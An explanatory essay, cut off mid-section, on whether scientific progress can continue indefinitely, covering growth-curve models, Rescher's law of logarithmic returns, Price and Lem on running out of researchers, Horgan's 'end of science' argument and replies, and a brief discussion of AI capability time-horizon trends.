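# Can scientific progress continue indefinitely? Diminishing returns and the case for a singularity

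## What would it mean for scientific progress to continue indefinitely?

Scientific progress is the growth of what people know about nature and of what they can do with that knowledge. For about three centuries it has been very fast. More people do research than ever before, they spend and publish more, and the resulting machines and medicines can do more. Writers have argued since the 1960s about how long this can last. Some hold that rapid growth must level off as discoveries become harder or as the supply of researchers runs short. Others hold that each advance speeds up later ones, and that progress will continue exponentially until it is too fast for people to follow, an event they call the technological singularity.

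The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because they count different things and partly because "indefinitely" is ambiguous. It can mean "with no end in sight" or "forever". A limit that prevents progress from continuing forever may be so far off that it has no bearing on whether an end is in sight.

### What is supposed to grow

Research effort is the people, money and machines that go into research. Publications are the papers and books that researchers write. Discoveries are the new facts and theories that some of those publications contain. Technological capability is what devices, drugs and methods can do, such as how many calculations a chip performs per second.

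Publications, scientific understanding and technological capability usually rise together, but one can grow without the others. A team that splits one result across three papers triples its publications without discovering anything extra. Thousands of physicists searched for the Higgs boson, and finding it in 2012 was a great discovery, but engineers have so far found no use for the particle itself. Capability can also grow before theory does, as when steam engines improved for a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824.

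Rescher's law, a proposed regularity described in Sandberg's (2009) *An overview of models of technological singularity*, holds that the cumulative number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of cumulative investment. Suppose that the total ever spent on science doubles every decade and that each doubling brings ten first-rate findings. The first and tenth decades then each yield ten, but the tenth costs 512 times as much. Second-rate findings may grow in proportion to spending, in which case the tenth decade would produce 512 times as many of them as the first. Whether real science follows the law depends heavily on who decides what is first-rate, but the example still shows why budgets and publication counts can be poor measures of the health of science.

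Research productivity is progress per unit of research effort. Most economists measure it as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. If 1,000 people once improved a technology by 2% a year and it now takes 10,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen by 90%, even though the technology is improving at the same rate. Economists call this diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort yields less than the one before.

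One problem with this definition is that it measures progress in percentages. Suppose ten researchers raise some measure of performance from 100 to 110, then to 120, then to 130, each adding one unit a year. The growth rate falls from 10% to 9.1% to 8.3%, and measured productivity falls with it. Someone who thinks progress consists of equal steps would see no decline.

### Four shapes of growth

One formula in Sandberg's overview, dx/dt = g · x^φ, covers three of the four shapes that matter. Here x is the quantity that grows, x₀ is its starting value and t is time. The constant g sets the pace, and the exponent φ (phi) expresses how strongly x speeds up its own growth.

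- **Linear growth** (φ = 0) adds the same amount each year: x = x₀ + g·t.
- **Exponential growth** (φ = 1) adds the same percentage each year, so the doubling time never changes: x = x₀ · e^(g·t).
- **Hyperbolic growth** (φ = 2 is the simplest case) has a percentage rate that itself rises as x rises: x = x₀ / (1 − g·x₀·t). The formula reaches infinity at the date t = 1/(g·x₀). Any φ above 1 leads to infinity at some finite date.
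- **S-curve or logistic growth** has a ceiling, K, and a brake that tightens as x approaches it: dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K). The solution is x = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · e^(−r·t)), and growth is fastest at half the ceiling.

In the table every curve starts at 100 and at first gains about 5 a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 10,000.

| Year | Linear | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
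| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 150 | 164 | 165 | 200 |
| 19 | 195 | 255 | 259 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 200 | 267 | 272 | infinite |
| 40 | 300 | 695 | 739 | – |
| 100 | 600 | 5,999 | 14,841 | – |
| 150 | 850 | 9,481 | 180,804 | – |

After twenty years the S-curve and the exponential differ by less than 2%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. By year 150 the exponential is nineteen times the S-curve. Raising the S-curve's ceiling tenfold, to 100,000, changes its value in year 20 only from 267 to 271. This is because the brake, 1 − x/K, is very close to 1 while x is small compared with K, so the S-curve grows almost exponentially. We can therefore estimate the growth rate from early data, but we learn almost nothing about the ceiling.

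In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) constructed a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until x reaches half its ceiling. Even unlimited, error-free measurements taken before that point could not reveal where the ceiling is, or that there is one.

Growth that looks exponential may still level off, but forecasters who fit S-curves to unfinished growth tend to predict the levelling-off too early. Sandberg and colleagues found that such fits typically put the turning point close to the time the fit is made. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, likewise warns that fitted S-curves are often biased toward a low ceiling. Oil is the standard example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasters announced an imminent peak while production kept rising.

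The same problem arises in a current dispute about AI. METR, which evaluates AI models, rates each one by its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and got a turning point of 6 June 2025. Their curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they had chosen their curve to minimise the error used in the comparison, and METR had not. The turning point also fell less than six months before the newest model in their data, from November 2025, which is about where one would expect an S-curve fit to put it whether or not growth was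 slowing. Ge and colleagues say that the data are not enough to settle the matter and that continued exponential growth is plausible. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR went on adding models to its chart until May 2026, and questions how well time horizons measure capability.

Ge and colleagues also proved that if several S-curves have turning points that come one after another, their product grows roughly exponentially, with a slowly falling growth rate, until the last turning point, and then flattens. A long record of exponential growth is therefore possible even if every technology behind it has levelled off. We cannot tell from such a record whether another technology will arrive in time to keep the growth going.

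Hyperbolic formulas can also fit real data well for a long time. A 1960 paper in *Science* described world population growth with a hyperbolic formula that reached infinity in 2026. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko checked the claim against data up to 2023. He found that population entered a hyperbolic regime around 1700 and that the infinity now falls in 2030. Sandberg notes, however, that actual population left the curve after 1970. He interprets an infinity in a growth model the way physicists interpret one in a theory of gravity, as the point where the formula stops applying and some other process takes over.

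### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about the future of science mix up at least these five statements:

1. Nature has nothing more to reveal.
2. Progress per researcher falls.
3. The number of researchers stops growing.
4. Progress continues at a steady rate.
5. Progress accelerates without limit.

Progress can continue even as progress per researcher falls, and the most common mistake is to assume it can't. Suppose a technology improves by 2% a year. If research productivity halves every twenty years and the number of researchers doubles every twenty years, the technology keeps improving by 2% a year, although research becomes steadily more expensive. If the number of researchers grows faster than that, progress speeds up while productivity falls.

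When productivity falls and the number of researchers also stops growing, progress must slow, though it need not stop. Whether total discoveries have a limit depends on how quickly productivity declines. Suppose a fixed number of researchers makes ten important discoveries in the first decade, five in the second, two and a half in the third, and so on, halving each time. Their total will never reach twenty. Now suppose they make ten in the first decade, half of ten in the second, a third of ten in the third, a quarter of ten in the fourth, and so on. This total has no limit, but it takes about 124,000 years to pass 100. Strictly speaking, such progress continues indefinitely, but it is disappointingly slow.

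A fixed number of researchers is harmless, on the other hand, if each of them becomes more productive, for instance through better instruments.

Falling research productivity is poor evidence that nothing is left to discover, which is a much stronger claim than any about productivity. Discoveries could keep getting harder to make without ever running out. Nor would steady productivity show that discoveries are unlimited. If the slowdown comes late, as Sandberg and colleagues describe, a finite stock of facts could show no sign of its limits until half of them had been discovered.

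If the stock of possible discoveries is finite, discovery cannot continue at a steady rate forever, let alone accelerate. In his overview, Sandberg describes this case as an S-curve whose ceiling is everything that can be known. He adds that other things of value might keep growing after knowledge stops growing. Engineers with a complete physics might still have a great deal left to build, just as a player who knows every rule of chess has not exhausted the game.

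Progress can be both steady and accelerating. Exponential growth is steady in percentage terms but accelerates in absolute terms. In the table, it gains 65 in the first ten years and 107 in the next ten. Growth "without limit" can also mean two things. An exponential eventually passes every bound but is finite on every date, whereas a hyperbola goes to infinity on a particular date. An argument for exponential growth therefore doesn't establish that growth is hyperbolic.

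### The wave, the wall and the singularity

Three pictures of the future recur in this debate, and all three appear in one sentence of *Summa Technologiae, or why the trouble with science is religion*, a November 2014 post on the blog Utopia or Dystopia. The post is about the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who feared that science would outgrow the supply of scientists. It contrasts talk of "exponential trends" with the possibility that the "scientific wave" of the past five centuries will run into a wall.

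If scientific progress follows a wave, it rises fast and then gradually levels off, so people living through the change should see growth slow well before it ends. If it hits a wall, growth continues until researchers meet a barrier they cannot pass, and they get less warning because the record beforehand may look like a pure exponential. If progress is exponential, it neither levels off nor hits a barrier within any period worth planning for, because new methods take over as old ones are exhausted.

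The wave can represent either the total stock of discoveries or the number made per year. If the total stock levels off, science is finished, but if the number per year levels off, science keeps adding to the stock at a constant rate for as long as people keep doing research. The curve has the same shape in both cases, so the claim that "science is levelling off" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which quantity is meant.

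"Singularity" is a looser word still. Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature. Four of them matter most here:

- The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), described a machine better than any human at every intellectual task, including the design of still better machines; he called the result an "intelligence explosion".
- For the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), it is the point at which minds greater than human ones make existing models of the future useless.
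- For the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, it is a future period in which exponential trends have made technical change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly.
- In mathematics it is a point at which a formula breaks down, as the hyperbola does when it reaches infinity.

Kurzweil says that growth rates will remain finite, so the objection that nothing physical can be infinite does not apply to his view. He also popularised the word "singularitarian" for someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it implies for their own life. Most writers now use it for anyone who expects a singularity, usually within decades.

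Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), argued that the modest versions of Good's, Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas support one another, but the strong versions conflict. Evidence for one kind of singularity can therefore count against another. If people can use smooth curves to date inventions decades ahead, the future is not unpredictable in Vinge's sense. And if machines start to improve themselves at the speed of electronics, as in Good's version, progress should outpace the old curves.

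Yudkowsky also mentions an older definition, from a list of questions and answers written by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. They defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before its development begins to slow. That is the midpoint of an S-curve, so someone who expects scientific progress to level off could still accept this kind of singularity.

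## Must the growth of science stop when it runs out of scientists?

Derek de Solla Price (1922–1983), a physicist who became a historian of science at Yale, brought the S-curve into this debate. He argued that research had grown much faster than the population for three centuries and that only people did research, so its growth had to slow before everyone on Earth was a scientist. His argument did not assume that little was left to discover. In 1964, Stanisław Lem used Price's figures and asked what a civilisation could do when it reached that point.

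### Price's growth law

In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, Price (1951) counted the papers in a broad field and a narrow one. In physics, the running total of papers listed in *Physics Abstracts* since 1900 doubled every ten or eleven years between the world wars. In the mathematics of determinants and matrices, the total doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 to about 1880, but after that mathematicians added a roughly constant number of papers each year. Price guessed that the research front had moved elsewhere and the field no longer attracted more people. A single field can therefore level off while science as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

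In his 1961 book *Science Since Babylon*, quoted on The Portal Wiki, he wrote that the number of journals had doubled about every fifteen years since the mid-seventeenth century. At that rate, the number grows tenfold in fifty years and a millionfold in three hundred. American science was growing even faster, doubling every ten years.

Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, argued that science grows exponentially because old science generates new science. The average paper received about one citation a year, and a new paper cited about twelve earlier ones. Every twelve existing papers therefore "produced" one new paper a year, a growth rate of about 8%.

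Price expected the growth to end because science had already grown by five orders of magnitude, and two more would give two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. "Scientific doomsday is therefore less than a century distant", he wrote in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History. His arithmetic is correct, since a hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, or 66 to 100 years at his doubling times of 10 to 15 years.

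Money would run out before people. According to a June 1963 review in The New York Review of Books, Price estimated that the number of good scientists rises only as the square root of the number of all scientists, while the cost of research rises as the square of that number. Doubling the number of good scientists would therefore take four times as many scientists and cost 16 times as much, and tripling it would take nine times as many and cost 81 times as much. The United States then spent 2 or 3% of its national product on research, so tripling its good scientists would have cost more than its entire national product.

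Price therefore expected growth to follow an S-curve, and in 1965 he estimated its timing. He thought the passage from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling periods, however high the ceiling is. On a logistic curve, this is the rise from about a quarter of the ceiling to about three quarters. He thought growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling behind the old trend since about 1950, so he expected the "virtual breakdown" to come between 1980 and 1995.

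He was less dogmatic about what would follow. A growth curve near its ceiling may start to swing up and down, as happens with the production of some minerals. It may also "escalate": conditions change and a new S-curve starts from the top of the old one. The founding of universities started such a curve at the end of the Middle Ages.

### Lem's information barrier

Lem, in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), credits Price in a note and starts chapter 4 from the same fifteen-year doubling of journals. Some of his extrapolations are careless. He says that the world's 100,000 journals would become a million by 2000, but his own doubling time gives only about 530,000. He also says that everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. Five ten-year doublings multiply a number by 32, so about 3% of humanity would have to have been scientists in 1964, which is far too many. His argument holds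 despite the wrong dates, because no group can keep growing faster than the population forever.

Lem's own contribution was to describe science as a communication channel, an idea he took from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Any channel can carry only so much information at a time. Science is the channel through which a civilisation learns about the world, and each additional scientist adds a little to its capacity. Discoveries raise new questions, which need more scientists, who make more discoveries. This feedback produces exponential growth for as long as there are people to recruit. After that, the questions keep multiplying but the channel's capacity stays the same. Lem called this point the "information barrier" or the "megabyte bomb".

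He did not expect science to stop there. He thought it would keep growing in proportion to the population, and that industry could draw on unused theory for another hundred years or so. He worried that scientists could no longer pursue all the research they were capable of, so someone would have to choose what to abandon.

Lem illustrated the danger with a lottery of a million tickets, a thousand of which win. If humanity buys them all, it gets every prize, but if it can afford only half, it may get none. Taken literally, the argument is weak, because someone who buys half the tickets at random should expect about 500 prizes, and the chance of getting none is less than one in 10^300. The argument is much stronger if the prizes are very unequal or the winning tickets are bunched together. If one discovery is worth more than all the rest combined, half the tickets give only an even chance of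 getting it. If most of the winning tickets are in one field, a government that closes that field loses them. Lem's examples of accidental discovery, X-rays and penicillin, fit this version, because nobody planning research would have known where to look for them.

The wrong choice could be fatal for a civilisation that needs a new source of energy. Lem pointed out that people must learn to use the next source while the present one still lasts. If coal and oil had run out at the end of the nineteenth century, he argued, physicists would hardly have had the industrial power to develop nuclear energy by the middle of the twentieth.

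He also thought discoveries were already growing more slowly than research effort. By his figures, the number of scientists doubles every ten years and the number of discoveries every thirty. The table starts both at 1.

| Years | Scientists | Discoveries | Discoveries per scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 60 | 64 | 4 | 1/16 |
| 90 | 512 | 8 | 1/64 |

Discoveries per scientist halve every fifteen years, but recruitment more than makes up for the loss. Lem gave no measurements for either doubling time, so the table illustrates his reasoning but is not evidence for it.

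Once the number of scientists stops growing, the rate of discovery depends on why discoveries have lagged behind recruitment, which his figures don't show. If scientists increasingly duplicate one another's work as their numbers grow, so that eight times as many people get only twice the results, a fixed number of scientists would keep making discoveries at a fixed rate. If instead discoveries become harder as the easy ones are made, each scientist's output would keep halving every fifteen years, however many scientists there were. The total future discoveries of a fixed number of scientists would then have a limit, as in the earlier example of halving output, here equal to about 22 years' work at the starting rate. Lem expected the chance of discovery to keep falling after the bend, which is closer to the second, much gloomier case.

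### Win, draw or defeat

Lem treated the crisis as a game between civilisation and nature with three main outcomes.

A **defeat** means that the civilisation finds no way around the barrier. It studies only a few fields, and then fewer still as each runs short of people. Because the sciences depend on one another, neglecting one field also harms the favoured ones. Shrinking physics, for example, would damage chemistry and medicine. Lem imagined some civilisations so specialised that they could withstand disturbances in their star but not an epidemic, and others that had given up studying their own history. The authorities might have to restrict births or the choice of profession. He expected centuries of rises and falls, though not necessarily a collapse.

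In a **draw**, the civilisation stops trying to keep up with nature. It builds an artificial world inside the natural one, closes itself off there, and produces information of a different kind. Lem called this "encystment". It requires energy for millions of years but breaks no law of physics, so he considered it possible, unlike faster-than-light travel.

A **win** means building channels of any capacity. Lem considered an army of artificial scientists, which now looks like the obvious remedy, and concluded that it would defer the crisis without overcoming it. Machines that do the same work as human scientists only add capacity to the same channel, and their number cannot grow forever either. Exponential growth would soon use up the extra capacity. If the need for researchers doubles every ten years, machines with a thousand times the capacity of all human scientists would meet it for only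 about a century, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. A million times the capacity would last about two centuries.

This argument is a good reply to the claim that machines would remove the limit altogether, but it is much less worrying if another century or two of rapid growth would be enough. It also assumes that the machines never become better at research than the people they replace. Lem considered "intelligence amplifiers" that would soon surpass human scientists and listed them as one possible form of a win, but a few lines later he described a different idea as the only one that could break through the barrier.

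That idea was "information farming", which Lem developed in chapter 7. He thought that brains are poorly suited to studying complicated things because conscious thought can handle only a few variables at a time. A skier's brain controls far more variables on a slalom run than a mathematician's does in a proof, but it does so automatically and without writing anything down. A chemist would need quadrillions of formulas to write out every reaction in an embryo's growth, yet a fertilised egg produces the finished organism without any. Lem wanted to grow scientific theories in a similar way. Molecules carrying pieces of information would combine, mutate and compete until they formed a theory, which scientists would receive without having to think it out.

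Lem called the proposal highly hypothetical. It addresses the narrowness of human thought, which more ordinary scientists would not. But his objection to artificial scientists seems to apply here too. A civilisation has limited matter and energy for its information farms, so they could not provide a channel of unlimited capacity.

### How the forecasts turned out

Lem was confident that the curve would bend between 1994 and 2034, 30 to 70 years after he wrote. In 1994 the Caltech physicist David Goodstein announced that it had already bent long before. Goodstein (1994), in *The Big Crunch*, counted the physics doctorates that American universities award each year. There were about 10 in 1900, 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970. That trend implied 10,000 a year by the time he spoke, but the number had stayed near 1,000 since 1970. He concluded that the exponential expansion of science was over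 and would never return.

Goodstein had good evidence that one discipline in one country had stopped expanding. His generalization to science as a whole is doubtful, because Price had shown in 1951 that a field can level off on its own.

Goodstein's other evidence, the number of journals, overstated the slowdown. He noted that Price's curve pointed to a million journals by 2000, whereas the world had only 40,000. But Price had plotted all the journals ever founded, including the many that had closed, while Goodstein counted only those still publishing. In 1965 Price used a round figure of 30,000 for journals still publishing. If that number had doubled every 15 years, it would have reached about 115,000 by 1994, so the real shortfall was closer to a factor of three than 25. That is still a marked slowdown, but only in the number of journals, and a journal can print more papers than it used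 to.

The number of papers did not level off. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four databases going back as far as the seventeenth century and found that the running total of publications had grown by 4.1% a year up to 2018, doubling every 17.3 years. This was somewhat slower than Price thought.

They also tested his S-curve, which fitted worse than a plain exponential for all publications together and for the life sciences, but slightly better for the physical and technical sciences. A series of exponentials, with growth rates that change around events such as the Second World War, fitted far better than either. So a single S-curve describes the record so far poorly, but the record doesn't rule out a distant ceiling.

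Recent yearly counts show no bend either. Scientists published 2.6 million science and engineering articles in 2018, after a decade of growth at 3.8% a year, according to US government figures in Instrument Business Outlook's *A Steady Increase*. The 2024 total was 3.5 million, as the Association of American Universities (AAU) reports from the latest edition of the same statistics. If the two totals are comparable, output grew by about 5% a year in between, slightly faster than a fifteen-year doubling requires. (Some of the increase may come from wider coverage in the underlying database.)

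*Is More Science Really Less Science* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls Price's forecast "strikingly false". That criticism is fair to the talk of doomsday in his 1963 book but not to his 1965 paper. In the paper, he predicted saturation only for the most developed countries and wrote that developing countries might keep the world total doubling at its usual rate. He also expected that no great country would again hold most of the world's scientific resources.

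China has since borne out much of this. Cobb (2026) reports in *Washington Update* that China's share of the world's spending on research and development rose from 5% in 2000 to 30% in 2024, when it overtook the United States for the first time. The two countries together account for 59%. World spending in 2024 was $3.48 trillion, according to *Discovery*, a report by NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science.

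The change in publications is even larger. A study by Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao, cited by the Washington think tank ITIF (2026), found that the American share of papers in the top 5% of journals fell from 60% in 1980 to about 25% in 2022, while China's rose from almost nothing to over 35%.

The supply of people was also much larger than Lem supposed. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2018, or roughly one person in 850. The number had risen by about 14% in four years, a rate that doubles it in about 22 years. This is much slower than the ten-year doubling that Lem assumed, but still faster than the population grew. If one person in fifty could do research, there would be room for about four more doublings, or nearly ninety years at that pace, though fewer if the world's population shrinks.

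Baker and colleagues credit the growth since 1900 mainly to universities, which trained the researchers, employed most of them and used teaching income to support their work. The figures below cover science, engineering and medicine, and some in the last column are approximate.

| | 1900 | 1950 | 1980 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and colleges publishing research | 130 | 260 | 7,270 | 38,200 | 41,000 |
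| Countries and territories publishing research | 26 | 36 | 162 | 206 | 220 |
| Mainstream journals | 92 | 486 | 3,902 | 8,337 | 9,500 |
| Share of young people in higher education | 0.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% | 30% | 40% |

They also point to collaboration across borders, which lets scientists share equipment and expertise. International teams wrote 2% of papers in 1980 and 26% in 2020.

Price's and Lem's dates were wrong because both men underestimated how many people had never had the chance to become scientists. But this does not refute their argument, because the sources of growth that Baker and colleagues describe also have limits. The number of universities and colleges publishing research rose more than fivefold between 1980 and 2010, but by only about 7% in the following decade. Almost every country now takes part in research. India and Africa each have about as many people as China and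 do far less research, so another surge like China's is quite possible. But the share of young people in higher education, which has risen 200-fold since 1900, can grow only another two-and-a-half-fold before it reaches 100%.

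## Could discoveries themselves run out or become too costly?

Price and Lem expected science to run short of people while there was still plenty to discover. Two other arguments concern the discoveries themselves. One is that the great discoveries are finite in number and scientists have already made most of them. If so, more researchers and better machines can't help much. The other is that discoveries never run out, but each costs much more than the last. In that case, more researchers and better machines would always help.

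### Discoveries that happen only once

A colleague reported that the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange (1736–1813) called Newton the greatest genius who had ever lived and the luckiest, because there is only one system of the world to discover. In the 1960s the physicist Richard Feynman compared finding the fundamental laws of nature to discovering America, which happens only once.

Lagrange's example has a problem, because there was a second system to discover. Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity in 1915, though Newton's laws still work very well for planets and bridges.

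The molecular biologist Gunther Stent gave the argument its modern form in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). He argued that some sciences have a clearly limited subject. Geographers can finish mapping the Earth, and chemists can finish working out the principles of how atoms combine, even if they never list every reaction. Biologists had recently learned how genes work, which left them only a few big questions, such as how life began and how the brain works. Physics looked more open-ended, but Stent thought that physicists would eventually reach phenomena too costly to study or too strange to understand. He also thought that people made comfortable by progress lose the drive to make more.

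Bentley Glass, another biologist, agreed with much of this in a 1971 article in *Science*. He compared scientists to explorers who have mapped a continent's main mountains and rivers and have only details left to fill in. The comparison works only if science is finite, which is what it should prove. Explorers knew that a continent was finite because they had reached its coasts, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be in physics.

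### Horgan's argument

The best-known version is *The End of Science* (1996) by John Horgan, then a writer at the magazine Scientific American. He summarised it a year later in Edge's *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, a post for a website where scientists debate one another. Horgan's claim concerns "pure" science, the attempt to understand nature for its own sake. His main premises are roughly these:

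1. Scientists discover truths about nature; they do not invent stories about it.
2. Their present picture, from quarks to galaxies and from the big bang to human beings, is essentially true, so it will still stand in 100 or even 1,000 years.
3. Most of the questions that scientists can still answer concern details within that picture.
4. The deep questions that remain are ones they cannot answer, such as what came before the big bang or why there is something rather than nothing.

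He concludes that pure science will bring no more revolutions, only incremental returns. Scientists who want more turn to what he calls "ironic science", speculation that nobody can test. His main example is superstring theory, which describes matter as vibrations of tiny strings. He says physicists would need a particle accelerator 1,000 light years around to observe the strings directly.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. A theory can be accurate wherever people have tested it and still be incomplete, as Newton's was. The two deepest theories in physics, quantum mechanics and general relativity, also do not fit together under extreme conditions, so at least one of them needs changing. Horgan answers that no affordable experiment could show how, but then the cost of instruments would be holding physics back while its theories were still incomplete.

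### "That's what they thought 100 years ago"

Horgan says nine out of ten people reply to him with the example of physics around 1900, when physicists supposedly believed their subject was complete, before relativity and quantum mechanics came along.

Horgan's first answer is that the story is false. Physicists in the 1890s were still arguing about whether atoms exist, and in *Is Science a Victim of its own Success?* Horgan cites the historian Stephen Brush, who called the "Victorian calm" in physics a myth. This is mostly right, though Albert Michelson, a future Nobel laureate, did say in 1894 that most of the grand underlying principles seemed firmly established. But the correction helps Horgan less than he thinks. If physics was unfinished in 1900 because deep questions were still open, it is unfinished now for the same reason, so he needs the fourth premise to tell the two cases apart.

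His second answer is that a few centuries of rapid progress don't guarantee more. He thinks the modern era is a fluke, a product of unusual social, intellectual and political conditions. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks progress must continue because it always has, but it doesn't establish when progress will end. A pessimist in 1900 could have made the same argument, with an even shorter record of progress, and would have failed to foresee most of modern physics and genetics.

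The record since 1996 is mixed. In 2002 Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of physics by 2020, and he won the bet. But in 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which hardly anyone had expected. In the Edge post, Horgan says a fact or theory is more fundamental the more widely it applies in space and time. By that standard the acceleration is about as fundamental as a fact can be. He could reply that it amended the big bang theory without overthrowing it, but then a discovery would have to be both broad and revolutionary to count against him, which is a much harder test.

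### Do answers always raise new questions?

Another common objection is that science cannot end because every answer raises new questions. Horgan agrees that new questions will keep arising, but he sorts them into two kinds. Some only fill in details, such as whether our ancestors first walked upright three or four million years ago. Others are deep but unanswerable, such as how probable our universe was, which we cannot work out because we have only one universe to study.

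The objection works only if some new questions are both important and answerable, and a growing list of questions doesn't show that any are. Horgan's sorting also has a problem, because people are bad at predicting which questions are unanswerable. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said we could never know the chemical composition of the stars. Within thirty years scientists were determining it from starlight.

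The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, gives a more ambitious reply in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that knowledge can grow without bound. For most of history it hardly grew, because societies suppressed criticism. In a reissued review of the book, *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch*, Horgan (2025) explains that Deutsch thinks this changed with the Enlightenment, when people learned to propose explanations, criticise and test them, and replace them with better ones. That method has no built-in end. Deutsch thinks the main danger is believing that we already have final answers.

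Deutsch also argues that anything the laws of physics permit is achievable, given the right knowledge. If some permitted achievement were impossible no matter how much people knew, that would be a regularity in nature, which scientists could test and explain. The impossibility would then follow from the laws of physics, which contradicts the assumption that those laws permit the achievement.

If we accept this, it rules out one kind of limit, but it doesn't establish how long an achievement would take, what it would cost, or whether there are endless deep truths to find. Deutsch expects deeper theories always to reveal still deeper problems, but he prefaced that claim with "I guess" in a 2018 interview with Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*. He doesn't think progress is guaranteed, either. According to Horgan's *My Weekend at "Rat Fest"* (2025), Deutsch said that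 civilisations have collapsed after wrong turns and could do so again, though he expects things to work out.

Horgan replies in the review that physics has stalled because taxpayers and politicians no longer want to pay for gigantic accelerators, and that theorists without new experiments turn to speculation. Deutsch can accept this, because an experiment that is too expensive today does not break any law of physics.

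### Horgan's second thoughts

In *My Doubts about The End of Science*, Horgan (2023) writes that studying the mathematics of quantum mechanics shook his belief that science has an accurate map of reality. Experts cannot agree on what the theory implies about matter, space or time, and physics now seems to him "ripe for revolution". He had argued that science was ending because the map was right, so this is a serious concession.

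He has not withdrawn the conclusion, however. In February, Horgan (2026) wrote in *Epstein and The End of "Pure" Science* that his gloomy book "wasn't gloomy enough", pointing to hype, unreliable results and cuts in American research funding. Horgan (2025) had already argued in *The End of Holy Shit Science* that most civilisations paid for knowledge because it gave them power, and that generous support for curiosity is a recent exception. Unlike the book's argument, these are reasons to fear that people will stop looking for discoveries, and they would apply even if the supply were endless.

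Horgan admitted in February 2026 that he had not foreseen ChatGPT, but he doubted that AI would bring genuine scientific breakthroughs. His evidence was that his students rely on it too much and that scientists use it to churn out poor papers. Those are good reasons to worry about education and publishing, but they are weak evidence of what AI can discover.

In May 2026 an interviewer asked him, in Flux's *Uncertainty makes science powerful — and incredibly vulnerable*, whether he would retract his claim. He declined, but said a couple of things gave him hope of revolutionary advances. He also said he had set applied science aside because it was hard to predict. He had been bolder in 1997, when he wrote that the limits of applied science were coming into sight and cited fusion power, ageing and cancer. He noted that American death rates from cancer had been roughly flat for fifty years. Adjusted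 for age, they have fallen by about a third since 1991.

### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko told Horgan that science was not hitting a wall. In a comment printed with Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 1*, he argued that easy problems are becoming rarer, so society has to put more resources into research and organise it into larger projects. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already built a theory on this idea in *Scientific Progress* (1978).

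Rescher held that there will always be more to discover about nature. He pictured research as exploration along physical scales such as temperature, pressure and energy. Once scientists have worked through what one generation of instruments lets them observe, they need more powerful instruments to find anything really new. Particle physics fits this picture well. Ernest Lawrence's first working cyclotron, in 1931, was about 11 centimetres across and accelerated particles to 80,000 electronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider's ring is 27 kilometres around, and its protons have about 85 million times as much energy.

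Rescher's law is F = k · log R, where F is the total number of first-rate findings so far, R is the total effort so far and k is a constant. The number of first-rate findings from each further unit of effort is therefore inversely proportional to the effort already made. The number of moderately important findings grows faster, for example with the square root of effort.

Suppose that total effort starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold in each period, and that each tenfold increase brings ten first-rate findings.

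| Period | New effort | Total effort | New first-rate findings | Effort per finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 900 | 1,000 | 10 | 90 |
| 4 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 900 |

As long as effort keeps growing tenfold, progress measured by the number of first-rate findings will look steady. The AI researcher François Chollet has likewise argued that science advances linearly even though the resources devoted to it grow exponentially.

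If effort stops growing after period 4 and stays at 9,000 units per period, the next ten findings will take ten periods because they require 90,000 units. The ten after that will take a hundred periods. Discovery continues forever, but it slows so much that a generation used to the old pace might well think it had stopped.

Rescher's law therefore makes the limits that Price and Lem described much more serious. Under the law, first-rate discovery slows almost as soon as the number of researchers levels off. But the law is an empirical conjecture, not derived from anything more basic, and a new kind of instrument or theory could make a whole class of discoveries easy again.

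### Gros's complexity barrier

Few people have tried to measure such a relationship directly. The physicist Claudius Gros tried in *Pushing the complexity barrier* (2012), choosing two cases in which progress has a natural unit.

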